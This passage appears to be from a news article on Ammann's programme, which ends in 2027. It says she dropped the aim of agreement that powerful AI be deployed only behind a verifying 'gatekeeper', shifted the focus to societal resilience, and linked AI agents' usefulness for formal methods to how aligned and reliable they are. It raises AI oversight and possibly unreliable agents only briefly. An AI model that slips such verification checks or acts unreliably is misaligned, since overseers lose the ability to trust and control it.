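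Ammann's plan also drops the programme's earlier political aim of building agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. She now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme, which ends in 2027, concentrates on making society more resilient. She leaves open how much AI agents can contribute to formal methods. She thinks this still depends on how aligned and reliable the agents are, even though the approach doesn't require anyone to trust them blindly.
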